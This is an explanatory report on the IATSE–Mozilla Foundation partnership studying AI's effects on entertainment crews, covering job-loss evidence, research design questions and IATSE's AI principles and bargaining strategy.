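# The Mozilla Foundation and IATSE partnership on AI and entertainment workers

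## What was announced, and who the two organisations are

On 4 December 2026 the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) and the Mozilla Foundation announced a partnership to study how artificial intelligence affects entertainment workers and to act on what they find. IATSE is the main union of behind-the-scenes entertainment workers in the United States and Canada and represents more than 170,000 people in film, television, live events, broadcasting and trade shows. The Mozilla Foundation is the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox web browser and runs its own grants, research and campaigns. The partnership has no results yet.

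IATSE (2026) described the plan, in a short release from Los Angeles, as part research and part practical work. The research will cover AI's effects on jobs, crafts, working conditions, privacy and creative work in film and television production, live events, broadcast, stagecraft and other parts of the industry. IATSE's members bring workplace experience, and Mozilla brings expertise in "public-interest technology", roughly technical knowledge that serves the public rather than a vendor. The partners did not explain what they mean by privacy, which could cover software that monitors people at work or the use of their voices and recorded work to train AI systems. A researcher would study those two things quite differently.

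The partners promised to "develop and implement practical approaches" that strengthen human agency, transparency, accountability, fairness and safety. Implementing them is an ambitious goal, because neither partner runs a film studio or a theatre. They could write a guide for crews, teach a course or build software on their own. To change how a studio uses AI, they would need the studio's consent, or a contract or law that requires the change.

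### Crews and their union

The film business calls most of IATSE's members "below the line". The phrase comes from production budgets, which traditionally list the writers, director, producers and leading actors above a line and everyone else below it. A production can employ hundreds of crew members. According to a Duke University account of AI in film production, their jobs include camera work, sound mixing, production design, costume design, lighting and logistics. According to the same account, crews worry that studios have an incentive to replace them with AI rather than give it to them as a tool, and that the films will get worse.

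IATSE members do very different kinds of work. In a 2023 statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, the IATSE officer Vanessa Holtgrewe counted at least 80 craft classifications in the union, from motion picture animator to stagehand, and said this variety made it hard to list all the ways AI would affect members. The partnership faces the same difficulty. An image generator directly affects an animator's work but hardly affects the work of someone who hangs lights for a concert, so a finding about "entertainment workers" in general would be of little use to either. The partners have not said which crafts they will look at first.

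The union is divided into locals, branches that each cover one craft or area. Local 695 represents production sound, video and projection workers in Hollywood. Local 764 represents wardrobe workers in television, Broadway and opera around New York City. A worker can belong to more than one local. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, describes one Hollywood video engineer as a member of both Local 695 and Local 600, which covers camera crews.

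Locals have their own officers, some of whom later hold posts in the wider union, which members call "the International" because it spans two countries. Patricia White worked for many years as a Broadway dresser and in the wardrobe departments of soap operas, according to the New York Fed's *Patricia White*. She became an officer of Local 764 in 1995, and in 2013 the International's executive board elected her a trustee. Mozilla's partnership is with the International. The announcement names no local as a participant, although much of the day-to-day knowledge of how AI is used on set is in the locals.

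### Collective bargaining and the studios

A union works mainly through collective bargaining, in which it negotiates one contract with an employer for a whole group of workers. US labour law requires an employer to negotiate pay, hours and working conditions in good faith with the union its workers have chosen. The contract runs for a fixed term and protects everyone whose job it covers. Visual effects workers at Apple Studios, for instance, won a first contract in autumn 2026 with minimum rates, guaranteed minimum hours, overtime pay and terms on AI, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Apple Studios Visual Effects Workers Secure First IATSE Contract*. If an employer breaks the contract, the union can file a formal complaint, called a grievance, and in most cases take it to an outside arbitrator whose ruling binds both sides.

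The major studios and streaming services bargain as a group through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). IATSE's contract with the AMPTP for Hollywood crews is the Basic Agreement. A companion contract, the Area Standards Agreement, covers film and television crews in many other parts of the United States. The current Basic Agreement includes rules on AI and runs from 2024 to 2027, so the union must negotiate its successor next year.

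The partnership with Mozilla is outside this system. No employer has joined it, and a crew member who loses work to AI could not file a grievance under it. But it covers more kinds of work than any single contract. The AMPTP's members make films and television, while the partnership also covers concerts, theatres and live broadcasts, where IATSE deals with other employers. In October 2026, John M. Lewis, the union's director of Canadian affairs, warned in a statement published by IATSE (2026) that companies with crews in both the United States and Canada may deploy an AI technology in one jurisdiction and withhold it in another. A study of the same tool in both countries could detect this, but the partners have not said whether they will include Canada.

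### The Mozilla Foundation and the Mozilla Corporation

Mozilla began in 1998 as a community project to write open source software, which anyone may read, use and change. The Mozilla Foundation, established in 2003, is a charity under US tax law. According to Mozilla's *Foundation*, it leads the group's "movement building", while its wholly owned subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, does the commercial work. The Corporation makes Firefox and has its own chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo. The group also includes several smaller bodies, among them a venture fund and a company that makes open source AI tools for software developers. Mozilla describes the whole group as a "double bottom line" portfolio, meaning it pursues both financial return and public benefit.

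IATSE's partner is the Mozilla Foundation alone, not the companies in the Mozilla group. Most of the group's software engineers work for those companies, which matters for the partners' hope, stated in the release, of creating "worker-centric technologies". The Foundation sells no AI itself, but it belongs to a group with a commercial interest in AI. That interest lies in tools for programmers and is small compared with that of the firms whose AI products studios buy, but the partners would do well to declare it when they publish research on which tools are good for workers.

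The Foundation is fairly small. When it hired its executive director, Nabiha Syed, in 2024, Mozilla said the Foundation had just over 100 staff and an annual budget of $30 million. That staff and budget covered all its programmes worldwide, though the figures are now two years old.

The Mozilla Foundation's work on AI goes back to 2019, when it made "trustworthy AI" the centre of its strategy. It published a long paper on the idea in 2020, and from 2021 it concentrated on transparency, bias and the handling of data. Most of this work concerned consumer technology, such as social networks, search engines and home assistants. The Foundation's *This is who we are* credits its research with changes at Tinder, TikTok and YouTube and in European law. This is useful experience in putting pressure on companies, but the workplace is a different setting. A person who distrusts a dating app can delete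 it, while a sound mixer who distrusts the studio's software usually has to use it or leave the job. Mozilla will depend heavily on the union in dealing with workplace technology.

The Foundation has become more involved in the arts in recent years. In 2025, it interviewed people in Hollywood about AI. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Detroit to Host First Gathering of Artists Reimagining the Future of Technology* (2026), it and the Doris Duke Foundation brought artists together in Detroit in November 2026.

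### Jillian Arnold and Ziyaad Bhorat

Each organisation put forward one person to speak for the partnership. IATSE's is Jillian Arnold, its first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer. The Hollywood Reporter's October 2026 interview with her, excerpted in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE's First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved in the Creation*, describes her as a video engineer and former cinematographer who had worked on the Oscars, the Emmys and NASA's coverage of the Curiosity rover's landing on Mars. In 2020 she became the first woman, and the first video engineer, elected president of Local 695 in its 90-year history, and members re-elected her in 2023. She chaired the union's AI subcommittee during the 2024 talks with the AMPTP. Later that year, in *AI in Hollywood*, Arnold (2024) told a workshop of machine learning researchers and creative professionals how below-the-line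 crafts were coping with the technology.

The union's president, Matthew D. Loeb, told its executive board of Arnold's appointment on 27 July 2026, at a meeting in Toronto. The news reached the wider public in October, when *IATSE Names Jillian Arnold Union's First-Ever Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer* (Manfredi, 2026) appeared in the trade publication TheWrap. The job is full-time, and Arnold gave up video engineering to take it. She advises Loeb and the rest of the leadership, and also works on contract negotiations, retraining schemes and government policy. The person who speaks for the research partnership will therefore also help prepare the union's case against the studios. This should get findings quickly to the people who can use them, but it also gives the studios an easy reason to call the findings partisan.

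Arnold supports the partnership because, she argues, new technology does damage when employers introduce it without asking the people who will work with it. She has made this point for some time. In *Let's talk about … AI and Washington, D.C*, a column in IATSE Local 695's winter 2026 magazine, she described meetings with policymakers, educators and technologists and wrote that workers need a real voice in how AI "is built and deployed". The column also lists eight AI principles that the AFL-CIO published in October 2025, one of which calls for a permanent place for workers in AI research and development. Arnold and other IATSE officers commented on the principles before publication, but their comments were mainly about copyright.

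The word "built" matters in that phrase because unions usually bargain over a tool only after a technology company has designed it and a studio has decided to buy it. By then, the union can negotiate only over how the studio uses it. If crew members help design the tool, they can object while it is still easy to change. But this works only if the developer wants to listen, and the Mozilla Foundation does not make the image, video and sound generators that crews worry about. The partners would have to build their own tools or find a company willing to let them help with the design, and they have not named such a company.

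Mozilla's spokesman is Ziyaad Bhorat, its vice president of imagination and strategic growth. According to his Mozilla Foundation biography, *Ziyaad Bhorat*, he is a Rhodes Scholar from South Africa with a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles. He runs the Foundation's fellowships and Creative Futures, its programme for experiments between art and technology. Arguing for the partnership in the release, he said nobody should want a few Silicon Valley firms to decide "what gets made and who gets paid to make it". He added that the industry has mostly courted studios and stars in trying to win Hollywood over to AI, but that the change has to happen among the crews.

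Bhorat had made a similar argument in September 2026, when the Foundation put up posters in New York that mocked Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and other technology billionaires and set them beside little-known technologists from its fellowships. One of these technologists was Rose Njeri Tunguru, who is building a system to help Kenyans check election results for themselves. Bhorat said in The News International's *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign* (2026) that the campaign aimed to dispel the myth that new technology can come about in only one way.

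The two cases overlap, and Arnold also wants to hold technology companies to account. But a union sometimes has to sign a deal with a company it dislikes because its members need the work, and a campaigning charity doesn't face that pressure. If an AI company offered IATSE decent terms in 2027, the partners might well disagree about whether to welcome the offer.

### What the partners have not yet settled in public

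The union's release appears to be the only public account of the partnership so far. IATSE calls the arrangement "formal", but neither side has published an agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what each owes the other or how either could leave. The partners gave no budget and did not say who will pay. They named no outside researchers, and no staff apart from Arnold and Bhorat. They also listed no deliverables, such as a survey, report, course or software. The release ends with a promise of more information about the partnership and "related worker-engagement efforts" as the work develops.

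The missing timetable may be the most serious of these gaps, because the Basic Agreement expires in 2027. In her fall 2026 column for IATSE Local 695, *Let's talk… Part 1*, Arnold wrote that she would spend the rest of the year preparing for the negotiations. She asked members to tell her what they were seeing on set so that their accounts could shape the union's proposals on AI. The union is already gathering evidence without Mozilla's help. Joint research could make that evidence more systematic, but only if it is finished before the two sides settle, and a careful survey of even a few crafts takes months. Later research could still be used in the next contract negotiations or elsewhere, for example in lawmaking.

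The partners also have not said who will own the data that workers provide. Crew members tend to move between productions and depend on the next producer to hire them, and a detailed account of how a studio used AI on a particular show could easily identify the person who gave it. Mozilla has long experience with data from volunteers, most visibly in Common Voice, which releases recordings of people speaking many languages for anyone to use. That openness suits a speech collection but would be dangerous for complaints about an employer, and for recordings of skilled people at work, which an AI company could use as training material.

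It is just as unclear who controls publication. If a study found that an AI tool saved editors several hours a week without eliminating any of their jobs, Mozilla would have good reason to publish it, but the union might prefer to keep it from the studios until the 2027 talks were over. Academic researchers who work with an interested party often get a written right in advance to publish whatever they find. Neither IATSE nor Mozilla has said whether the partnership has such a rule.

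## What is known about AI's effect on crew jobs

Film and television crews have lost a lot of work since 2022, but nobody has shown how much of that loss AI caused. The evidence so far points mostly to other causes. It is also limited, because most of it consists of job counts for whole industries, which don't show what happened to specific groups such as boom operators or compositors, who combine separate images into one shot.

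### The forecast of 204,000 affected jobs

*Future Unscripted* (2024), by the consulting firm CVL Economics, surveyed 300 executives and managers in six American entertainment industries in November and December 2023. Of these, 120 worked in film, television and animation. Three quarters of all respondents said generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video, had helped their division eliminate, reduce or merge jobs. In a widely quoted forecast, the firm predicted that generative AI would disrupt about 203,800 payroll jobs in the United States by 2026.

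The three-quarters figure is hard to reconcile with another answer in the same survey. Only 25% of respondents said their firm had a generative AI programme in place, and another 47% said it was planning one or had just begun. Taken literally, these answers mean that a few managers had cut or merged jobs with AI's help before their firms had planned to adopt it. Perhaps their staff were using ChatGPT informally, or perhaps the managers read the question loosely. The figure is also a share of managers rather than jobs, so someone who merged two posts counts the same as someone who closed a department.

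CVL Economics based its forecast on the managers' answers to two questions: what percentage of jobs they expected AI to consolidate or replace over the next three years, and which roles it would affect most. It used the answers to calculate a "displacement score" for each industry and for some occupations, then supplemented the scores with employment statistics, data on the skills each occupation requires, and job advertisements. It forecast that AI would consolidate or replace 118,500 jobs in film, television and animation, or 21.4% of about 555,000. The forecast was 52,400 jobs for games and 1,800 for music, which leaves about 31,000 for the other industries in the survey.

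A job counts as disrupted when AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant amount of its tasks, according to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site that summarised the press coverage. The 204,000 could therefore include an assistant editor who no longer logs footage by hand but keeps the job. CVL Economics wrote in its conclusion that the number did not necessarily mean 204,000 job losses, but elsewhere in the same document it called the jobs "displaced", so it is understandable that some readers took the number for a forecast of layoffs. The estimate is also too low because it leaves out freelancers, and it makes the overall effect look worse than it is by ignoring any new jobs that AI creates.

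Four organisations commissioned the survey: the Animation Guild (IATSE Local 839), the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation. Brandon Jarratt, who sat on the Guild's executive board, said at the time that the Guild would use the results to prepare for contract talks. The Guild's plan is a reason to be cautious about the survey's framing, but less so about the answers, since the respondents were managers with no obvious wish to help a union. They may have had a different bias, because executives in late 2023 had good reason to sound enthusiastic about AI.

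The three years are almost over, but the forecast is still very hard to check because official statistics count jobs, not how many are disrupted. US employment in film and video production fell by 19% between December 2023 and February 2026. This is not directly comparable with the forecast of 21.4%, because CVL Economics used a much broader definition of the industry and was not forecasting job losses. The fall also has several other causes, including lost market share. A Los Angeles County study co-written by CVL Economics in November 2026 attributed more than three quarters of the fall in local film production to this, as Hall reported in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (2026).

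The Animation Guild followed the survey with its own report, *Critical Crossroads*, from a task force set up in April 2023. According to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Report Raises Alarms about AI's Industry Impact*, the task force surveyed members in March 2024 and found that 67% did not view generative AI at work favourably and some 61% were extremely concerned about their job prospects. Every respondent wanted the contract to forbid studios from using AI to replace covered work, 87% wanted to stop studios training AI on members' work, and 75% wanted minimum staffing or guaranteed weeks of employment. Only 46% made paid training in AI a priority. The survey measured what animators feared and wanted, which was useful to the Guild's negotiators. For its claims about which roles AI was changing, the task force relied on the CVL survey.

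### Employment since 2022

The most detailed national figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), which tracks film and video production jobs by month. These jobs fell 36%, from a high of 289,100 in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, almost certainly uses this series in reporting that production jobs fell by over 35% between those two months. The statistic directly follows a sentence about Los Angeles, so it is easy to mistake for a local figure.

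The size of the fall depends heavily on which months are compared. October 2022 was the top of a boom, and the February 2026 figure was preliminary and unusually low. The fall would have been 31% if the comparison had ended in January 2026, and it is 24% if measured from February 2020, just before the pandemic. Those are still terrible losses for the workers affected, but a researcher who measures AI's effect from the 2022 peak would first have to account for the large part of the fall that came from the ordinary end of a boom.

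Los Angeles County has had a fall of almost exactly the same size. Its film and television industry averaged 92,454 private payroll jobs in 2025, which Hall puts at 36.3% below the 2022 peak and 21.3% below 2019. The county lost 4,000 film and sound recording jobs in April 2026, according to the California Employment Development Department. In the second quarter, crews filmed on location in the area for 4,711 shoot days, 12.7% fewer than a year earlier, according to *Film, Television Projects Falter but Tax Credits Bring in New Work* (2026). Nationwide, film and sound recording lost another 3,600 jobs in June, according to Manfredi's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (2026).

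Hours would be a better measure than jobs for this workforce. A payroll counts a grip, who rigs equipment on set, once whether he worked two days that week or five. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that people behind the camera had logged 36% fewer hours since 2022. This matches the fall in jobs, which suggests that the remaining crew members are working about as much as before on average, although many of them could still have very little work.

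### Strikes, fewer commissions and production elsewhere

The national decline happened in stages, and their timing helps rule some explanations in or out. The table divides up the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly figures.

| Period | Change in US film and video production jobs | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2023 | −37,300 | The streaming boom ends |
| April to October 2023 | −47,700 | Writers strike from May, actors from July |
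| October 2023 to February 2024 | +28,700 | Strikes end and filming resumes |
| February 2024 to February 2026 | −47,600 | Production stays low; AI tools spread |

AI can hardly explain the first stage of the job losses. More than a third of the total loss had happened by April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and studios could not have replaced 37,000 people with new software in that time.

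The strikes account for most of the job losses in the second stage. TheWrap's *Entertainment Industry Lost 45,000 Jobs Due to Strikes* reported the government's count of jobs lost in film and sound recording between May and September 2023. About 60% of the production jobs lost during the strikes had come back by February 2024. The strikes may have done lasting damage, for instance by giving studios time to cancel projects, but they do not explain well why another 47,600 jobs were lost after everyone had returned to work. AI could plausibly have played a part only in this last stage, when the other two causes were at their strongest.

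One of these is that companies are commissioning less. Streaming services had competed to produce new series, spent more than their subscribers paid them, and then cut their budgets. Hall reports that the number of American streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022 and fell to 414 in 2025. The other is that production has moved. Los Angeles County's share of those series dropped from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. That works out to about 98 series in 2025, slightly more than in 2019, but the county would have made about 143 at its old share. Variety blames high labour and living costs in Los Angeles, along with more generous incentives in other states and countries that now have their own experienced crews.

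When a series moves from Los Angeles to Atlanta or Vancouver, the new crew may well belong to IATSE. Such a move can therefore hurt a Los Angeles local badly while doing much less harm to IATSE as a whole. But moves within the United States cannot explain a national fall of 36%. That work went abroad, was never commissioned, or was partly taken over by software.

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), by the economists Patrick Adler and Taner Osman, is the most direct attempt to separate AI's effect on jobs from other causes. They found that California lost about 114,000 creative jobs between late 2022 and 2025, and concluded that AI was not responsible. Their main tool was shift-share analysis, which divides a change in employment into three parts. The first is the change that would have occurred if the state's creative industries had followed the national economy. The second is the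 change due to how those industries performed nationally compared with the economy as a whole. The third is the remainder, which is specific to the state. In California, the remainder was a loss of 57,000 jobs, half the total.

Shift-share analysis cannot support so firm a conclusion. If AI had destroyed film jobs at the same rate everywhere, the losses would appear in the industry part, and the method could not separate them from losses caused by the end of the streaming boom. Adler and Osman therefore ran a second test, using three published measures of the extent to which AI could do the tasks in each occupation. They found that the most exposed quarter of creative jobs had grown faster than jobs in the rest of the state's economy. They also found that the industries most exposed to AI were not those where California had fallen furthest behind the country.

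This is better evidence against AI being the main cause, but it is weaker for crews than for writers or programmers. One of the three measures is specific to language models, and another dates from 2021, before image generators were good enough for professional use. The exposed group also includes software developers, a large occupation in California, whose hiring could easily hide losses among a few thousand effects artists. Statistics Canada (2026) applied an exposure index to Canadian jobs and found that those in film, video and sound recording were potentially more exposed than those in other sectors. The index measures which tasks AI might do, and the employment data are from 2021, so the result can't show what has happened since.

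Other recent studies broadly agree with Adler and Osman. The W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Christos Makridis of Arizona State University found little evidence that artists' employment or wages suffered after ChatGPT appeared. Stanford economists reached a similar view of the whole economy in SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, although they thought AI might be partly to blame for the poor job market for new graduates. Axios (2026) attributed the film and music industries' losses to the end of the streaming boom, mergers and production leaving the country.

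*Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) makes the opposite case. It uses government statistics compiled by the journalist Joseph Politano, which show that the United States lost more than 200,000 creative jobs in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. The data don't identify a cause. The argument that AI is responsible relies on the losses having begun at about the time ChatGPT came out, but streaming budgets also began to collapse around then.

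Interested parties on both sides have helped fund the research. The companion volume to the California study, Otis College (2026), lists Sony Pictures Entertainment and the Snap Foundation among its supporters, and unions and artists' groups backed the CVL survey. This funding does not prove bias, but crews and studios can each point to a study that the other side helped fund.

### What has changed in each craft

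Industry-wide job totals could stay level even if AI transformed one craft but not another. Adler and Osman also interviewed more than 20 creative professionals in visual effects, post-production, animation, motion graphics and software between late 2025 and early 2026. The interviewees described AI taking over particular tasks, mainly ones with a clear right answer, but none described it as having replaced an entire role or workflow.

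In visual effects, these tasks include rotoscoping, which means tracing a figure frame by frame to separate it from its background, and painting out the wires that hold up stunt performers. AI does both fairly reliably because mistakes are easy to see. It did much worse when a shot had to match what a director had in mind. The owner of one effects company described a high-profile television production on which paying 15 artists to correct AI output cancelled out the savings. AI was creating work for those artists, at least for a time. The interviews ended early this year, and AI models have improved quickly since, so corrections on a similar production would probably cost less today.

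In editing, losing tasks to AI seems most likely to lead to losing jobs. AI now logs and transcribes footage, which assistant editors used to do. One video editor told the researchers that there was no longer a budget for an assistant and that people talked instead about the "great tools" available. Otis College presents this as a shift in budgets and says entry-level jobs are not yet shrinking at scale, though an assistant who wasn't hired might see it as a lost job. Assistants learn to edit by working next to an editor, so if productions stop hiring them, the resulting shortage of skilled editors won't appear in employment figures until years later.

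One editor admitted to hiding their use of AI for fear of seeming expendable, which gives editors another reason to be wary of surveys. If many do the same, employers and researchers will underestimate how much of the work AI already does. Work is scarce in any case. *Hollywood editors are hurting. Can a new tax credit change things?* (Guzman-Lopez, 2026) reported in September on a California bill meant to help editors, sound designers and other post-production workers. A tax credit can bring work back from another state or country, but it would do little for an editor who had lost work to software.

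Much of the evidence about sound jobs is still prediction. About a third of the film and television leaders in the CVL survey expected AI to displace sound editors and re-recording mixers, who blend the final soundtrack, while about 15% expected it to displace animators and storyboard artists. The Otis interviews add one confirmed use, adjusting the length of a piece of music to fit a scene, which is only part of a music editor's work.

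Concept artists, who design characters and settings before filming, were early to report trouble. Among film and television firms in the CVL survey that had adopted generative AI or were preparing to, 39% were using it for character and environment design and 44% for 3D models. Nicole Hendrix, a co-founder of the Concept Art Association, said in early 2024 that studios were merging and cutting roles and that many artists were out of work. This was just after the strikes, when many people in Hollywood were out of work for other reasons. An art director at a video game studio later told the Otis researchers that the studio used no AI at all, partly because players were so hostile to it and partly because it wasn't efficient enough at 2D art.

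AI could affect camera and lighting crews by a different route. A tool doesn't have to operate a camera to put a camera operator out of work, because a producer can generate a shot instead of filming it. Hannan recounts that in October 2025 the investor Kevin O'Leary, who was promoting his first film role, argued that AI extras could save productions millions of dollars. Human extras need costumes, make-up, transport and a lit set, so IATSE members would lose some of that money as well as the extras themselves. CVL Economics mentions a second possibility, which is that AI lets a crew load landscapes onto the large screens used as backdrops in virtual production within seconds. A production that does this may need fewer days on location. In both cases each filmed day could need as many people as before, while the number of filmed days falls. (The 27% of game companies that told CVL Economics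 they used AI for lighting and texturing meant light inside a computer-generated scene, not lamps.)

According to Census Bureau figures in the Otis study, 41% of broadcasters used AI in some part of their business, compared with 19% of firms in performing arts and sports and 20% of all American firms. About a third of the film and television leaders in the CVL survey expected AI to displace broadcast technicians. Wilkins reports that over the four years Politano examined, broadcasting lost many jobs while the performing arts gained them. This pattern is consistent with AI eliminating jobs where firms use it, but equally consistent with viewers leaving broadcast television and audiences returning to theatres after the pandemic.

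The Census Bureau found 26% of film and sound recording firms using AI in December 2023 and later put adoption in film at 43%, but part of that apparent rise comes from a change in the survey question. The earlier question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, while the later one covers any business function, including billing and email. Several production studios told the Otis researchers that they mainly used AI for such functions, and Netflix told shareholders in 2026 that it was concentrating on AI for advertising and merchandising. A studio that says it uses AI may therefore not have changed any crew member's job.

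### A study that could isolate AI's effect

To separate AI's effect on crew jobs from other causes, the partners would need to compare similar productions that do and don't use a given tool. They could start with television series, whose episodes are similar from year to year. For each series, they would record the hours each craft worked per episode before and after some of the series adopted the tool. The estimate of AI's effect would be the change in hours on the series that adopted it, minus the change over the same period on those that didn't. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

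Suppose editing an episode takes 400 hours on two groups of series. Producers of the first group then adopt an AI editing tool, and editing time drops to 320 hours in that group and 360 in the other. Budgets were falling everywhere, which accounts for 40 of the 80 hours lost in the first group. The tool's effect is the other 40 hours, or 10% of the original work. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would attribute all 80 hours to AI.

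The calculation's weak point is that producers choose whether to adopt AI tools. A producer under orders to save money may buy a tool and hire fewer people in the same month, and the calculation would then attribute to the tool cuts that would have happened anyway. Comparing series whose budgets changed by similar amounts would help. A better test would be for a studio to introduce the tool on some shows a season earlier than on others, choosing the first group by lottery.

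Sample size is also a problem. If editing hours on a typical series vary by 20% from one season to the next for ordinary reasons, the researchers would need about 63 series in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 10%. Few studios make that many comparable shows. Visual effects can be studied faster because a single production can contain hundreds of shots. A company could randomly assign similar shots to artists with and without the tool and record all the time spent on each, including corrections. This might take weeks rather than years, although the result would apply only to that company's kind of work.

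Neither version would capture work that never reaches a set. If AI makes production cheaper, companies might commission more series and hire more crews, or they might generate whole scenes and film less. To detect either change, the researchers would have to look at hours per episode alongside yearly counts of productions and filming days in each region.

Researchers would first need the hours worked in each craft. Most of these records already exist for productions under the Basic Agreement, because employers pay into the crews' health and pension plans according to hours worked, but union and employer trustees run those plans jointly. Researchers would also need each production's budget, location, episode length and number of effects shots, as well as the hours worked at outside effects companies, including foreign ones. Without this information, a job that moved to a foreign contractor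 would look like a job eliminated by AI.

A reliable log of who used which AI tool, for what task and when, would be the hardest data to obtain. Opinion surveys, such as the one Mozilla ran among its Hollywood participants in 2025, can't provide it. Crew members could keep the log themselves, but those who already hide their use of AI would want assurance that employers couldn't trace entries to them. The log would have to distinguish losing a task from losing paid work, because the 2024 contract's rule on AI prompts covers displacement. The budgets and contractors' invoices belong to the studios, none of which has joined the partnership. IATSE and Mozilla would have to persuade at least one studio to share these records, or the union would have to bargain for access in 2027.

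## IATSE's AI principles and its research with Carnegie Mellon University

Three years before the Mozilla partnership, IATSE set up a body to study AI with outside experts. The union's president, Matthew Loeb, announced the IATSE Commission on Artificial Intelligence on 11 May 2023, according to Below the Line (2023), a news site about film crews. Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, and IATSE's contracts with the studios would expire the following summer.

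### The Commission on Artificial Intelligence

IATSE (2023) said in its launch announcement that it wanted the commission to include members, union representatives, academics and people from the technology industry, but it named nobody. The commission had to study how AI might change the jobs under the union's contracts, and consider how contracts, laws and training could change so that everyone involved got a fair share of the productivity gains.

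Research can measure those gains, but the union and the studios have to negotiate how to share them. Suppose an AI tool lets an editor finish five days' work in four. The studio could pay for four days, pay for five and get a better cut, or pay the same weekly wage for a four-day week.

Loeb compared AI to the arrival of sound and colour in film, which the union had also adapted to. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because sound created a new craft for film crews but also put thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films out of work.

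The commission's report was due at the executive board's midsummer meeting, which opened in Chicago on 31 July, according to the union's quarterly bulletin (IATSE, 2023). That left 81 days for a union with at least 80 craft classifications. The commission could collect what members and experts already knew in that time, but it could hardly have measured AI's effects on each craft.

By the end of the year, Loeb was describing the commission's purpose more narrowly. In remarks IATSE (2024) published after a Senate forum on AI, he said the union had created it to help give members the skills to deal with the technology. Training had been part of the plan from the start, and a union can provide it much more easily than it can forecast which jobs will disappear. The union's education department had already produced free online video courses on AI for members. In *Building Solidarity*, published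 in Local 695's magazine in autumn 2023, Delhauer described the courses as the first of many such efforts.

### The eight core principles

The union published eight principles on AI on 5 July 2023, almost four weeks before the commission's report was due, so they mostly describe planned work rather than findings. The table summarises IATSE's *Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2023) and shows the main way the union would have to pursue each one.

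| Principle | What IATSE committed itself to | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive approach | Combine research, alliances, education, lobbying, organising and bargaining | All of these |
| Research | Learn how members and employers use AI, forecast its abilities, define its types and find the crafts most at risk | Research |
| Collaboration | Work with outside experts, other unions and copyright groups, including some abroad | Research and law |
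| Education | Train members for the changes AI brings to their work | Training |
| Organising | Bring workers in new, AI-related jobs into the union | Organising |
| Rights, job security and jurisdiction | Defend equal protection for workers who use AI, and oppose job losses from it | Bargaining |
| Political and legislative advocacy | Seek strong copyright law, pay for work used in AI, and openness about AI systems | Law |
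| Collective bargaining | Negotiate AI terms in future contracts and demand that employers disclose their use of AI | Bargaining |

"Jurisdiction" here means the work that a union's contract reserves for the people it covers. A studio could give a task to an AI system, or to a technician with a new job title, and then argue that the task no longer belongs to the union. A union can guard against this by protecting its jurisdiction and by organising workers in new jobs.

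IATSE's principles, including that AI "should not lead to job losses", would not bind studios unless the union could get them into a contract or a law. IATSE preferred contracts, arguing that legislation "could take years or may never come at all".

IATSE also declared AI's impact on working conditions and roles a mandatory subject of bargaining. Under US labour law, employers must negotiate over mandatory subjects, such as pay, but may refuse to discuss others. A studio could agree that it had to negotiate over the effects of a new tool, for instance retraining or severance pay, and still insist that the decision to buy the tool was its own. Unions call this negotiation over effects impact bargaining.

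The research principle was the most detailed. One of its aims was to clearly define the different kinds of "so-called" artificial intelligence so that contracts and laws could regulate them. Clear definitions are necessary because effects artists and sound editors have used software with some machine learning in it for years, and a contract that restricted all "AI" might cover tools that nobody objects to. A definition limited to text generators would leave out the image and video tools that worry most crews. The exact wording could also decide the outcome if a dispute went to arbitration.

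The union also promised to identify "urgently" which crafts and locals faced the greatest immediate risk. Holtgrewe (2023), in *Written Statement*, gave senators a partial answer that November, with examples but no ranking. She said that productions under IATSE contracts already used AI in picture editing and animation, and that it was helping scenic designers and concept artists. She also predicted a future in which studios hired animators as freelancers only to fix AI output, or used AI to replace art directors, costume designers and audio-visual technicians.

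A ranking would have been especially useful in 2024 because each local was about to make its own demands. In IATSE's bulletin, Loeb explained that the previous talks, held during the pandemic, had covered only issues common to all the locals. By the time the contract expired, the locals would have waited six years to raise problems specific to their crafts. A general warning about AI would have given limited help to a local deciding whether to use its bargaining power on AI or on another issue, such as staffing.

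The principles set off a debate among members, according to The Hollywood Reporter's *IATSE Reckons With AI* (2023). The debate is understandable because the union promised both to "embrace new technologies" and to oppose job losses from them. These aims conflict when a tool saves labour, unless the studio uses the saved time to make more or better films, a decision the union does not control.

IATSE's principle on legislation calls for fair pay when AI developers use entertainment workers' work to train their systems or generate new material. Even sympathetic readers could interpret it differently. Delhauer paraphrased it as a call for fair pay for workers who use AI. An animator whose old drawings trained a model has a different claim from one who uses the model today, and she might need to make it against a company that never employed her.

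Delhauer's article also suggests that IATSE was thinking at least partly about monitoring at work when it included privacy among its bargaining aims. He wrote that the principles grew partly out of talks in Washington, where IATSE's political director, Tyler McIntosh, and other labour representatives met officials from the White House and the vice president's office. The participants discussed employers that used AI to track performance and flagged workers for problems that did not exist. Monitoring may still be a concern for the union, now that privacy is one of the subjects of its research with Mozilla.

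### The Carnegie Mellon framework

According to Carnegie Mellon University, IATSE asked the university's Block Center in early 2024 to assemble experts from several disciplines who could analyse how AI would affect the industry's jobs and recommend policies. The center, which works on technology and society, already had a partnership with the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute, one of the allies IATSE had named in its principles.

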